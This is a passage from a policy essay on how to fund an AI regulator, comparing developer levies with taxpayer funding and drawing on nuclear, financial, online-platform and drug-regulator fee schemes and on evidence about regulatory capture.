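A private regulator is attractive because it can move quickly, but every approval and appeal that supervision adds slows it down. Frazier describes how this happened in the securities industry. In the 1930s, the SEC's chairman wanted the exchanges to govern themselves while the government kept a shotgun "behind the door". Gaps in their self-governance became clear over time, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more control over their rules and disciplinary decisions.

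Frazier would divide the work among several private bodies, each covering one kind of risk and answering to an existing agency. A body for cybersecurity might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. The private bodies would write standards and test models. The government would decide whether to fine a developer or block a release, or an agency would promptly review such decisions before they took effect. The arrangement makes constitutional sense, but it could complicate the funding because a general-purpose model can pose both cyber and biological risks. Its developer might owe a levy to each body and pay for some of the same office costs twice.

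### Whether developers should pay

Congress can legally charge developers, but that doesn't mean it should. The three claims usually made in favor of charging them are each weaker than they first appear: that developers create the need for oversight, that they profit from the activity that requires it, and that whoever causes a cost should pay it.

Developers create most of the need for oversight, even if everyone benefits from it. If nobody trained frontier models, New York wouldn't need an office to read reports of incidents involving them. Similarly, restaurant inspections protect diners, but a town needs inspectors only if it has restaurants. The public benefit is therefore not enough to show that everyone should pay for AI oversight the way they pay for the police.

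Developers also benefit from oversight. The hospital from the earlier example can't easily check the model behind its note-taking software. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that organizations using AI tools built by others rarely have access to the developer information they would need to evaluate those tools. If a credible public body had examined the model, the hospital might be more willing to buy the software.

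The objection is much stronger for work that would be necessary regardless of what the paying developers did. A public institute might study a foreign model that anyone can download, or help hospitals defend themselves against criminals who use such a model. The developers on New York's register didn't create the need for all of that work. Charging them for it because they are rich and easy to find is closer to taxation than to cost recovery, though it may be good politics.

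Politicians have long used profits as a reason to charge regulated companies. The Supreme Court's 1974 opinion quotes a congressional committee that wanted the FCC's fees to cover all of its activities, so that taxpayers would pay nothing, "in view of the profits regulated by this agency". But some developers don't make a profit. A company can have large sales and still lose money, and a new one may have almost no sales. If five developers split a $10 million bill equally, each would pay $2 million. That would be 20% of revenue for a company with sales of $10 million, and 0.002% for one with sales of $100 billion. A charge like this could discourage new competitors, which would protect the established companies it was meant to burden.

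A revenue threshold like New York's deals with most of this. The Secretary of Transportation set a much lower threshold for pipelines, exempting gas operators with less than 10 miles of pipeline because billing them would have cost more than they owed. These were 23% of all gas operators. A modest levy would also rarely keep a company out of the market, because training is already so expensive. *Certified Safe* put the cost of training the most capable models at over $100 million in 2024, so even a $2 million levy would have added at most 2%. The cost of complying with the rules, including hiring private assessors, is a more plausible deterrent.

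Profit is a weak reason for a regulatory fee. A levy does less harm to a developer that can afford it, but that doesn't explain why the developer owes the money. If lawmakers want to charge AI companies because they can afford it, a tax on profits does that directly and spares companies that are losing money.

The principle that whoever causes a cost should bear it explains this. But the developer may pass the levy on to the hospital, just as telephone companies can pass their contributions on to customers. If that happened, a politician who had promised to make AI companies pay would have misled people.

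A weaker form of the principle still holds. If the hospital pays more for its software, it covers some of the cost of overseeing the model, and people who don't use AI are spared that cost. Customers of airlines and banks also pay for safety through prices, and few people find this unfair. The argument is less convincing when the hospital is public, because taxpayers then bear the cost whether or not they use AI.

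A levy also applies the principle only in part, because it recovers the cost of supervision, and the harm a model might cause could be far larger. If the regulator divides the bill by revenue, a careful developer and a reckless one with equal sales pay the same amount. To give the reckless one a reason to change, lawmakers would need a charge that rises with risk or a rule making it pay for the damage it causes. They shouldn't expect a levy to make models safer except by funding the regulator's work.

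### The case for taxpayers

Appropriations give elected politicians control over the regulator's budget. The majority opinion in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's case traces the idea to seventeenth-century England, where Parliament began granting some of its money for only a few years at a time, so the king and his ministers had to come back every year "cap in hand", in the words of a historian the opinion quotes. An AI regulator that could block a product used by millions of people would have a lot of power, and a yearly vote would give Congress a chance to ask how it was using that power. The Court upheld the Bureau's permanent funding but noted that it made the Bureau less accountable to Congress. The Regulatory Review's *Why the Court’s CFPB Decision Is Correct and Important* (2024) also supports the ruling while calling time limits on agency funding generally a good idea.

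Tax funding is simpler, too, because nobody has to define "large developer" or argue about how to split the bill. It also means the regulator doesn't depend on the companies it oversees for its income. A regulator with a $100 million annual budget would cost only about 30 cents per American per year. If general safety research helps everyone, it seems reasonable for everyone to share the cost.

The argument against relying on Congress is that it has given the federal AI center about $10 million a year, while the companies the center tests spend billions. Politicians can also use a yearly vote to punish a regulator for an unwelcome finding. Congress has avoided this in finance. It has long funded nearly all financial regulators outside the annual appropriations process, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services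 Association of America*.

Congress could vote on the regulator's budget each year and still charge developers for it. The pipeline charges worked this way, since the Secretary could spend them only as Congress had approved in advance. If Congress voted $28 million for an AI regulator under the same rules, developers would owe at most $29.4 million. This spares taxpayers but doesn't protect the regulator, because if Congress cut the budget to $5 million, the levy would fall too. Lawmakers have to choose between giving the regulator a secure income and controlling its budget every year.

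### Splitting the bill

The arguments favor mixed funding over relying only on fees or only on taxes. Developers have the strongest obligation to pay for reviews of their own models and for routine supervision. Taxpayers have a better reason to pay for general research and for work on models whose developers aren't on the register. A regulator with a $100 million budget might collect $15 million in service fees and $45 million from a levy, and ask Congress for the remaining $40 million. If Congress then refused to pay for research, the regulator could still investigate accidents.

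The regulator would need a rule for deciding which work belonged in which part. A scientist might spend the morning testing a developer's model and the afternoon writing a paper on testing methods, and her salary would have to be divided between the two. If Congress cut the research budget, managers would be tempted to classify the paper as supervision. Developers would have good reason to inspect the accounts, which could limit waste but would also take up staff time.

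The split may not last, either. In 1964 the FCC's filing fees brought in about a quarter of its appropriation. By the end of the decade, budget officials and congressional committees wanted much more, with one committee wanting the industry to cover the full amount. In the 1980s, Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to recover 33% of its budget from charges, then 45% for fiscal 1988 and 1989. Nuclear companies went to court, arguing that the Commission could charge only for specific services that provided "value directly to identifiable beneficiaries", as a Justice Department brief (1988) summarized their position. A legislature short of money will usually find it easier to raise the industry's share than to raise taxes, so developers that agree to pay 60% of a regulator's costs should probably expect the figure to rise.

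## How a cost-recovery scheme sets the total and divides it among firms

A legislature that wants developers to pay most of a regulator's costs still has to turn that decision into invoices. Regulators of nuclear plants, financial firms and online platforms already do this every year, and their schemes follow roughly the same steps. An AI regulator with an invented budget of $260 million might go through them like this:

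1. List the regulator's activities and mark the ones that the law lets it charge for.
2. Estimate the cost of everything: $90 million for staff, $110 million for the computing power to run tests, and $60 million for overhead such as offices, lawyers and IT.
3. Subtract public money, here $40 million for general research and for work on models whose developers the regulator can't bill.
4. Subtract the expected service fees, here $20 million for reviewing models before release.
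5. Divide the remaining $200 million among the developers as a levy, and send out the bills.
6. After the year ends, compare the receipts with the actual costs and put the difference into a later bill.

### What goes into the total

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now recovers far more of its budget through fees than it did in the 1980s. Congress requires it to recover approximately 100%, apart from certain excluded activities. According to its *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), the budget was $971.5 million and the exclusions were $152.6 million, so the industry had to pay $818.8 million, about 84% of the budget.

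Some of the excluded work benefits the whole country, such as $14.4 million for homeland security. Other exclusions cover discounts. The NRC exempts nonprofit educational institutions, which costs $13.7 million, and charges small businesses less than their share, which costs $10.4 million. Taxpayers cover both amounts, so a university's exemption doesn't raise a power company's bill. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial firms, treats charities the same way, according to its *Cost Recovery Implementation Statement*. In New York, by contrast, large developers pay for the office's work on startups.

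The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) excludes much less from its fees. Under this law, the European Commission charges the largest online platforms and search engines for supervising them. The supervision cost €42.6 million in 2025, according to the Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). The EU's general budget paid for only another €3.6 million of related work, such as writing policy guidance and monitoring national laws.

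The costs excluded from the levy matter to a developer as much as the formula for dividing the bill. In the hypothetical budget, the $40 million of public money lowers every developer's levy by a sixth.

Staff cost much more than their salaries. The NRC charges $337 for an hour of staff time. It calculates this rate by dividing $788.9 million in salaries, program support and corporate costs by the 2.34 million hours that its frontline staff spend on direct work. About $154 of the rate pays the people doing the work, about $49 supports their programs, and about $133 covers the agency's corporate services and inspector general. An AI regulator that billed developers only for its scientists' pay could easily leave half its staffing costs uncovered.

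Under this method, the hourly rate can rise when staff leave. The NRC expected to have about 121 fewer frontline positions in 2026, mainly because of resignations. Its hourly rate rose by 6%, even though the costs the rate covers fell by 3%, because it had to spread its overhead over fewer hours. An AI regulator whose scientists kept leaving for better-paid jobs at the developers would have the same problem, and those developers would pay a higher hourly rate as a result.

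Computing power would probably be a bigger expense for an AI regulator than for any of these bodies. In the EU's platform scheme, IT systems, software and IT specialists accounted for nearly €11 million, about a quarter of the cost. A regulator that ran its own tests on frontier models might spend more on computing than on staff. It could rent the capacity at a steady annual cost, or buy its own machines and have to decide when to charge firms for them.

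ASIC recovers capital spending in the year it makes the investment. If an AI regulator did that with a $90 million computing cluster, the developers on the register that year would pay for all of it, and a developer that joined a year later would benefit for free. Spreading the cost over a three-year working life would add $30 million to each year's bill. This seems fairer in an industry where companies can grow quickly, but the regulator would need to borrow the money.

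Developers might also give the regulator free model access or computing credits. If one developer gave credits worth $10 million, the levy would fall for every firm. The law could let the donor subtract the gift from its own bill, but the regulator would then need to value the gift, and the list price of credits can be far above what it costs the developer to provide them.

Investigations are harder to budget for than routine work, since one large case can cost as much as a year of inspections. ASIC has a special account for big enforcement matters. Each year it recovers the fixed amount the government grants to this account, regardless of how much ASIC spends from it. It divides that amount among parts of the industry according to a three-year average of enforcement activity, so one big case affects their levies less in any single year. A similar account would suit an AI regulator, which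 might go two years without a serious accident and then have to investigate one for eighteen months.

### Hourly fees, and how to avoid charging twice

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) charges hourly fees for services such as reviewing a license application or inspecting a plant, and recovers the rest through annual fees. In fiscal 2026, service fees were expected to bring in $188.2 million and annual fees $630.6 million. The annual levy therefore makes up more than three quarters of the charges, even in an industry with many license applications. An AI regulator with fewer applications to review would probably depend on its levy even more.

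The NRC budgeted $682.4 million for regulating operating reactors and subtracted the $158.6 million it expected to collect in service fees. After small adjustments, that left $527.6 million to raise through the annual fee. The NRC divided this equally among 95 reactors, at $5.554 million each.

Without the subtraction, a plant owner would pay for an inspector's time twice, by the hour and through the annual fee. The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill explicitly guards against this. It would let the regulators of essential services, such as energy and water, recover the full cost of overseeing cyber security through a mix of fees and direct charges. According to the UK government's *Cost recovery* (2025), they couldn't charge twice for the same duty or make a profit.

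The bill would also help companies check this. A regulator would have to consult them on its charging scheme, publish the scheme, and charge only in line with it. At the end of each cycle, it would publish what its work had cost and how much it had over- or underspent. A law on AI could also require staff time records, since a total alone can't show whether the levy includes a review that a developer has already paid for.

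Since August 2026, the NRC has also capped its service fees for some reviews, under an executive order meant to speed up its decisions. A cap limits what an applicant pays for a slow review, but the hours above the cap still cost money. In a scheme that recovers nearly all its costs through fees, other companies would presumably pay the excess through their annual fees unless taxpayers covered it.

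### Billing before or after the costs are known

The European Commission bills platforms in advance, using a forecast of its costs. At the end of 2024 it charged them for the €58.2 million it expected to spend in 2025, but it spent only €42.6 million. About half of the €15.65 million surplus came from staff costs, because the Commission hired people later than planned. It will take the surplus into account in its 2027 estimate, so the platforms have in effect lent it the money for about two years. A platform that leaves the scheme before then might never benefit from the credit.

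ASIC, by contrast, calculates its levies from actual spending. Between January and March 2027, it will bill firms for the financial year that ran from July 2025 to June 2026, with payment due in April 2027. Firms can't be overcharged because of a bad forecast, but they have to plan their budgets before they know exactly what they owe. ASIC publishes estimates to help them. Its estimate for 2025–26 is A$400.5 million, a fifth more than the A$334.2 million it recovered for the previous year.

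A new AI regulator would struggle to wait that long for its money, so billing in advance seems the better choice. Its first cost forecasts would probably be poor, since it would be hiring specialists in a competitive market, and developers could expect some large corrections to their bills. It would also need public money to get started. The EU's general budget paid for work on the DSA before the first fees came in, and Britain's Online Safety Act became law in 2023 but the first invoices went out only in October 2026.

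That British scheme carries any surplus or deficit into the following year's fees. The part of the Act titled *Duties of providers of regulated services* also requires Ofcom, the communications regulator that runs the scheme, to publish a yearly statement of what it received, what companies still owe and what the work cost.

### Dividing the bill

Nearly every levy uses some version of one formula:

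F_i = B × w_i / Σw

Firm i pays F_i = B × w_i / Σw, where B is the bill, w_i is the firm's size on some chosen measure, and Σw is the total of that measure for all the firms that pay. A firm with a quarter of the total pays a quarter of the bill. If w is 1 for every firm, they all pay the same.

Suppose the AI regulator has to collect its $200 million from five developers with a combined revenue of $140 billion. In the last column, each developer pays a minimum of $5 million plus a share of the other $175 million in proportion to its revenue.

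| Developer | Revenue | Equal shares | Revenue shares | Minimum plus revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60 billion | $40 million | $85.7 million | $80 million |
| B | $50 billion | $40 million | $71.4 million | $67.5 million |
| C | $20 billion | $40 million | $28.6 million | $30 million |
| D | $8 billion | $40 million | $11.4 million | $15 million |
| E | $2 billion | $40 million | $2.9 million | $7.5 million |

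With equal shares, E pays 2% of its revenue and A pays less than 0.07%. With revenue shares, each pays about 0.14%. Equal shares work better for the NRC because it charges per reactor, so a company with ten reactors pays ten times as much as a company with one, whereas AI developers have no such obvious unit to charge for.

ASIC uses both approaches. It first divides its costs among 52 subsectors, such as insurers or credit rating agencies, based largely on staff timesheets. In some subsectors every firm pays the same, while in others each pays a minimum plus an amount that grows with its business. Subsectors pool the cost of supervision among similar firms, so a single firm doesn't bear the full cost of an investigation into its own conduct. They would spread costs much less among AI developers, because with only five developers, a subsector might contain one company, which would bear the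 full cost of its own supervision.

### Ofcom's percentage and Meta's objection

Ofcom divides its online safety costs by the combined revenue of the companies that have to pay, and charges each company the resulting percentage of its revenue. A company pays if it has at least £250 million in qualifying worldwide revenue, unless less than £10 million of its revenue comes from UK users (Ofcom, *Online safety fees*, 2025). In *Implementation of the Online Safety Act*, Kendall (2025) accepted the worldwide revenue threshold on the government's behalf and wrote that companies earning money from online services should cover the cost of regulating them.

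Over 40 companies submitted notifications for the first year. The Arabic-language news site Arab48 (2026) reported in May that Ofcom expected £164 million from online safety fees this year, out of a total income of £233 million. If every company that submitted a notification paid, the fees would average roughly £4 million per company, but the largest will pay far more.

A threshold like this creates a jump in the fee, because a company that reaches it owes the percentage on all its qualifying revenue. The jump needn't be large. At the 0.14% rate in the five-developer example, a company that reached New York's $500 million threshold would owe about $700,000. ASIC avoids the jump in some subsectors by charging only for activity above the threshold.

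Meta has challenged Ofcom's method in court. Its lawyers say the method leaves "a handful of companies such as Meta bearing the vast majority of Ofcom's costs", according to Anews' *Meta challenges UK media regulator over fees, fines* (2026). Meta wants each country to base its fees on the services regulated there. Ofcom replied that it had struck a "careful balance", as CNA's *Meta challenges UK online safety watchdog* reports. The High Court heard the case in October, and The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* reported at the end of the month that a ruling was still to come.

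The total that Ofcom collects in fees depends on its costs, so basing fees on UK revenue instead of worldwide revenue wouldn't reduce it. The change would move some of the bill to companies that earn an unusually large share of their revenue in Britain. Suppose two companies split a bill of £66 million. One earns £100 billion worldwide and £4 billion in Britain, and the other earns £10 billion worldwide and £2 billion in Britain. They would pay £60 million and £6 million if fees were based on worldwide revenue, and £44 million and £22 million if they were based on UK revenue.

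Local revenue better reflects how much of a company's business the regulator oversees, but worldwide revenue is harder to manipulate because a company can sometimes choose the country in which it records a sale. The choice is less clear-cut for an AI regulator than for Ofcom, since much of the work of testing a model doesn't depend on how many local customers it has.

### The EU's user count and income cap

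Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023), the European Commission divides the EU's platform fee among services based on their number of users. It starts with an equal amount for each service, adjusts it for the number of days the service was covered that year, and then scales it according to the service's average monthly users in the EU.

No company pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income, calculated for the whole corporate group if the group publishes consolidated accounts. Insurance Journal (2025) describes the fee as 0.05% of net income, but that is the maximum. If the cap reduces one company's fee, the Commission divides the difference among companies still below their caps, and repeats this until it has allocated the whole bill.

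The cap protects companies that lose money and makes their competitors pay more. Meta and TikTok complained that the cap exempted loss-making rivals with many users, according to Arbiterz's *Meta, TikTok Win EU Tech Fee Court Battle*.

A cap of 0.05% of net income is too low for the five AI developers, because they would need combined profits of at least $400 billion to raise $200 million, and their combined revenue is only $140 billion. A cap of 1% could work if A earned $20 billion in profit, B earned $15 billion and D earned $1 billion, while C and E lost money. C and E would pay nothing, and D would pay its maximum of $10 million. A's bill would rise from $85.7 million to $103.6 million, and B's from $71.4 million to $86.4 million. Charging C nothing despite its $20 billion in revenue is hard to justify if the regulator spends as much time on C's models as on B's.

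Meta and TikTok also objected to how the Commission counted users. The Commission used a common method that relied in particular on data from two outside firms, SensorTower and Similarweb, as the General Court's *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025) describes. It attached the method to the decision it sent each company.

In September 2025 the General Court annulled the 2023 fee decisions for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The method used to calculate the fees was an essential part of them, so the Commission should have adopted it in a delegated act, a general rule made through a more formal procedure. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025), the General Court found no error in the companies' obligation to pay. It left the fees in place for up to 12 months after the judgments become final to give the Commission time to adopt the method through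 the correct procedure.

Both cases were on appeal when the Commission reported in March 2026, so the 12 months hadn't started. Nine other cases about fees from 2024 and 2025 were also pending. All the platforms had still paid their latest fees on time, a total of €54.8 million, so the litigation hasn't left the regulator short of money. But putting the counting method in a formal rule from the start could have avoided some of the litigation. New York hasn't yet said what its "pro rata" shares are proportional to, and would be wise to do so in a rule well before it sends the first bill.

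User numbers would be a poor measure for AI. Brandstätter (2026), in *EU platform user-counting rules create legal uncertainty beyond Big Tech*, found that the lack of a clear method for counting users was still causing uncertainty for smaller platforms in August. AI developers would have more trouble counting users than platforms do. When a hospital's doctors use a model through a vendor's note-taking software, the developer may see only the vendor's account and not know how many doctors use the model.

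### Revenue, computing power, models or hours

Revenue is the easiest measure to check, because companies already report it and auditors examine it. It also tracks ability to pay fairly well. But it is a poor guide to how much work a developer creates for the regulator, or how dangerous its models are.

Training compute, the measure behind the 10^26 threshold, is closer to what the regulator cares about, and developers near that threshold already have to track it. If E had used 10% of the five developers' training compute, it would pay $20 million, seven times what it would pay based on revenue. The regulator would have to decide whether failed training runs count and rely on records that no financial auditor checks. A developer that found a more efficient way to train an equally capable model would also pay less, although the model would need just as much testing.

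The difficulty in charging by the number of models is defining a model. A developer might release large, medium and small versions and update each every few months. If every version counted, the developer would have a reason to release fewer or to describe a new model as an update. The DSA has a milder version of this problem, since its fee calculation starts with the number of services. Google's legal challenges cover the fees for five services: Maps, Play, Search, Shopping and YouTube.

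Charging by hours of scrutiny comes closest to the principle that whoever causes a cost should pay it. If the regulator spent 30% of its time on E, E would owe $60 million, or 3% of its revenue. But a developer might hesitate to report a strange test result if it had to pay for every hour of follow-up, and a developer under investigation would have a reason to accuse officials of padding their hours.

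A combination would probably work best. The regulator could charge by the hour for reviews that every developer has to go through, and divide its remaining costs among developers in proportion to their AI revenue, with a minimum fee for any developer that trains a frontier model. It could include the time its staff spend on incident reports in those shared costs, so that reporting an incident costs a developer very little.

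### Companies that are hard to bill

Some companies don't fit a simple formula, and the choice of measure can change their bills completely.

| Case | Revenue | Training compute | Number of models | Hours of scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab with little revenue | Pays almost nothing | May pay a lot | Pays as much as a giant with the same number of models | May owe more than it earns |
| Conglomerate | Depends on whether its other businesses count | Pays for its AI work only | Pays for its AI work only | Pays for its AI work only |
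| Foreign open-weight developer | May have no local revenue | Hard to verify | Easy to count, hard to collect | Easy to record, hard to collect |
| Model used only internally | Often missed | Counted if disclosed | Counted if disclosed | Counted once the regulator examines it |
| Exit of the largest payer | Leaves a large gap | Depends on its share of training | Depends on how many models it had | Leaves a smaller gap, since the work goes too |

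A lab that is funded mainly by investors and has only $50 million in revenue would owe about $71,000 at the 0.14% rate, so other developers would pay for nearly all of its supervision. A minimum fee of $5 million would be 10% of its revenue but a tiny part of its training budget. Spending is a better measure than revenue of what such a lab can afford, which is a reason to copy the spending test in the July FRONTIER Act.

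Charging a conglomerate on its total revenue would count sales unrelated to AI. Suppose developer A's $60 billion comes only from AI, but A belongs to a group with $400 billion in total sales. If the group's whole revenue counted, A would pay $166.7 million of the $200 million, and B's bill would fall from $71.4 million to $20.8 million because A's group has other businesses, such as advertising.

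Ofcom counts only the revenue connected with the regulated parts of a service. Companies have to divide mixed revenue on a "just and reasonable" basis and explain their method. Revenue from an unregulated service can also count if the company wouldn't have earned it without the regulated one. That test would be hard to apply to AI. If a search engine uses a model to write answers next to its advertisements, some of the advertising revenue probably depends on the model, but nobody can say exactly how much. Ofcom had to ask some companies for more information in the first year, and an AI regulator should expect to spend time on similar questions.

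An open-weight developer publishes its model for anyone to download and run. If the developer is based abroad and has no local sales, the regulator may need to study the model but have no practical way to make the developer pay. The regulator would have no sales to block, and companies will already have copies of the model. Under rules like Ofcom's, the developer would owe nothing if its local revenue were low enough, however much it earned elsewhere.

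ASIC has a similar problem with unlicensed operators, which generally pay no levies. It charges the cost of pursuing them to the most closely related licensed firms, on the grounds that this work protects those firms and the market. In the invented budget, taxpayers pay for the equivalent work on AI models. If the regulator followed ASIC and charged $15 million of that cost to the five developers, their combined bill would rise to $215 million.

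Internal models are a problem for any measure based on sales or users. A developer might keep its most capable model for its own research, where it earns no money directly and has no outside customers. That model could still be the company's riskiest. If the developer also sells other models, it will pay something under a revenue levy, but the amount won't reflect the regulator's extra work on the internal model. A charge per internal model would reflect that work, but it would also give the developer a reason not to disclose the model. Since the regulator depends on disclosure to know the model exists, it seems better to pay for this work from the shared levy.

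### When the largest payer leaves

If developer A stopped training frontier models and left the scheme, the other four would have a combined revenue of $80 billion. Dividing the same $200 million in proportion to revenue would raise each of their bills by 75%, whereas equal shares would rise by only 25%, from $40 million to $50 million. The measure that charges small developers least therefore also makes their bills depend more on whether the largest one stays. Both increases would be smaller if the regulator could cut its costs when A left, but it would still have the same offices and most of the same computing equipment.

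If A instead bought B, the revenue-based fees of C, D and E wouldn't change, but equal fees would rise to $50 million for each remaining company.

Companies join and leave existing schemes. The NRC gained a paying reactor when the Palisades plant in Michigan returned to operating status, which lowered the fee for each of the others by about $59,000. In Ofcom's much smaller scheme for on-demand video services, an expected payer stopped providing its service. Ofcom's *ODPS fees statement 2026 2027* shows that the total to be collected fell from £162,736 to £158,616, and that Ofcom will recover the shortfall the following year.

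If developer A left without paying its $85.7 million, and the regulator added the whole shortfall to the next year's $200 million, the remaining developers would pay two and a half times their original bills. B alone would owe $178.6 million. Recovering the shortfall over three years would still double their bills in the first year. The regulator would need a reserve or a loan from the Treasury to cover the gap in the meantime, and Congress would have to authorize either one before the money ran out.

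## Whether paying the regulator gives developers influence over it

In the five-developer example, developer A pays $85.7 million of a $200 million levy. A regulator that gets 43% of its levy from one company has a reason to keep that company happy. This is the main objection to charging developers for their own supervision. It could lead to capture, in which a regulator puts the interests of the firms it oversees above those of the public. The argument has four steps:

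1. The regulator needs the money to pay its staff and run its tests.
2. A developer can withhold the money, take it to another regulator or assessor, or bargain over the terms on which it pays.
3. The regulator's staff know this.
4. They go easier on the developer, for example by accepting a promise when they should order a change.

This can happen without bribery. An official who expects fifty colleagues to lose their jobs if the regulator fights A may sincerely come to find A's explanations convincing. But this kind of influence depends on every step in the argument, so a legislature can prevent it by making any one of them fail. Most remedies target the developer's power to withhold fees, move or bargain.

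| Design | What it changes | What a developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory payment | The developer can't withhold the money | Pay late, sue, or leave the market |
| A statutory rate or formula | The developer can't bargain with the regulator over its bill | Lobby the legislature to change the law |
| A pooled fund that pays assessors | The developer can't stop paying an assessor it dislikes | Supply so much of the pool that its views still count |
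| Assessors that someone else chooses | The developer can't switch to a more lenient one | Offer the assessor other work, or its staff jobs |
| A reserve | The regulator can manage without one payer for a while | Wait until the reserve runs out |

### What drug companies bargain for

Drug companies have paid the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review new medicines since Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in 1992. A company has to go through the FDA to sell a drug in the United States, so it can't take its fee elsewhere. But the FDA's power to collect the fees expires every five years, which gives the industry a regular chance to bargain. Holland & Knight's *FDA User Fee Act Reauthorization* (2026) explains that the agency and the industry negotiate both the fees and "performance goals", such as how quickly the agency will review applications. Congress then passes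 a law to put the agreement into effect, and treats it as must-pass because the FDA depends on the money.

The current fee authority expires on September 30, 2027. Negotiating the next agreement took 127 sessions, according to Orelli's *BIO 2026* (2026). Minutes the FDA published show that industry representatives asked for a more detailed breakdown of the agency's costs and reviewed the draft finance section. The two sides also discussed the program's reserve, according to RAPS's *PDUFA VIII*, so the industry had a say in a reserve that would make the FDA less dependent on it. By April, the industry appeared to have replaced a $10 million penalty for companies that first test a drug on humans abroad with a $2 million discount for those that do so in the US (BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026)). The public could comment on the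 proposed agreement from August to October, after more than a year of negotiations.

The drug industry mainly wanted faster reviews, and it got them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) puts the average review at more than 29 months in 1992, and the median approval time today at 12 months for standard drugs and 8 months for priority ones. The Chamber represents business, and it is probably too generous in giving the fee program all the credit. Still, hiring more reviewers is an obvious way to speed up reviews, which also benefits patients. Steven Grossman, a consultant quoted in BioSpace's *Rare disease reform, CMC risk, reshoring US trials top of mind*, said that the money buys timely reviews and more reviewers, but "does not buy yes".

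A deadline might still make approval more likely. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) studied 1,034 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. Under the fee agreements, the agency aimed to review nine out of ten drugs by a deadline, and missing that target could have cost it tens of millions of dollars in fees. The deadline for priority drugs was six months. A priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the chance had fallen to about a twelfth of its sixth-month level. There was no such peak before the fee program.

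The researchers then looked at 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. Compared with other drugs, those the FDA approved in the last two months before their deadlines had 3.27 times the odds of later getting a black-box warning (a prominent safety warning on the label) and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons.

The FDA had already disputed an earlier version of this research, in which Carpenter reported in 2008 that 14% of drugs approved close to the deadline later had serious safety problems, against 3% of other drugs. After the FDA pointed out errors, Carpenter revised the figures to 15% of 88 drugs and 5% of 226, but argued that the agency's own records contained mistakes (KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*). An FDA official had said that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before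 the deadline (Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*). Carpenter's revised figures put only 88 of 314 drugs in that group, so the two sides may have classified approvals differently.

In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli also challenged the 2012 study, saying it contained data errors and left out obvious differences between drugs that could explain the result. With their corrections, the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli had been an FDA economist during the 2008 dispute, so neither side was neutral. The rush before the deadline looks real, but the safety effect remains unproven.

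Even if deadlines were proven to make drug approvals less safe, that wouldn't show that fees cause capture. All the drugs in the safety comparison went through the same fee system, and an agency funded entirely by taxpayers might also rush to meet a deadline. The clearer lesson is that drug companies can't choose their regulator but can bargain with it, and they help write its performance goals because its funding keeps expiring. If Congress created an AI levy that expired every five years, developers could use each renewal to ask for a 30-day limit on safety reviews. A time limit may be reasonable, but Congress should decide on it separately from the funding.

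### The bank that paid an eighth of its regulator's budget

The Office of Thrift Supervision regulated thrifts, which are savings institutions that mainly make home loans. The largest was Washington Mutual, with $300 billion in assets. From 2003 to 2008, it paid at least $30 million a year in fees, or 12–15% of the agency's revenue, according to the Senate report *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. The agency oversaw about 765 institutions in 2009. An equal share for each would have been about 0.13% of the agency's revenue, so Washington Mutual paid roughly a hundred times that.

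From 2004 to 2008, OTS examiners repeatedly found serious problems with Washington Mutual's lending, property appraisals and risk management. The bank promised to fix them and didn't. The OTS took no enforcement action until the bank was losing billions of dollars, and at times it obstructed examiners from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insured the bank's deposits. The government seized the bank in 2008. Senator Carl Levin, who led the Senate investigation, called the funding arrangement a "clear conflict of interest" (InvestmentNews' *Chummy OTS blew it on WaMu*). Levin's report also described the agency as treating the bank like a "constituent", according to Financial Planning.

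This fits the capture argument closely, but it is a single case, and investigators studied it because it ended in disaster. The agency may have been lenient for other reasons, such as a belief in voluntary correction or optimism during a housing boom. Banks could also switch regulators by changing their charter, so the OTS had a reason to accommodate them that an ordinary levy wouldn't create.

The FDIC is also funded by banks, through insurance premiums, yet it wanted tougher action against Washington Mutual, which makes it harder to blame industry funding alone. One likely reason is that the FDIC has to pay depositors when a bank fails, so leniency could cost it far more than one bank's premiums. An AI regulator wouldn't normally lose money when a model it had approved caused harm, so it would need another reason to be strict. One option is to require it to publish any serious safety problem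 that a developer hasn't fixed within, say, 90 days. Such a rule would have exposed Washington Mutual's problems years before the bank failed.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence that payment can corrupt oversight comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured emissions and reported to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year randomized trial with the regulator, covering 473 plants in two industrial regions (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

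The 240 plants in the control group kept the old system, in which each plant chose and paid its auditor. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably making up readings. For the other 233 plants, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
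- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The least accurate quarter got 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate half got 52,500.

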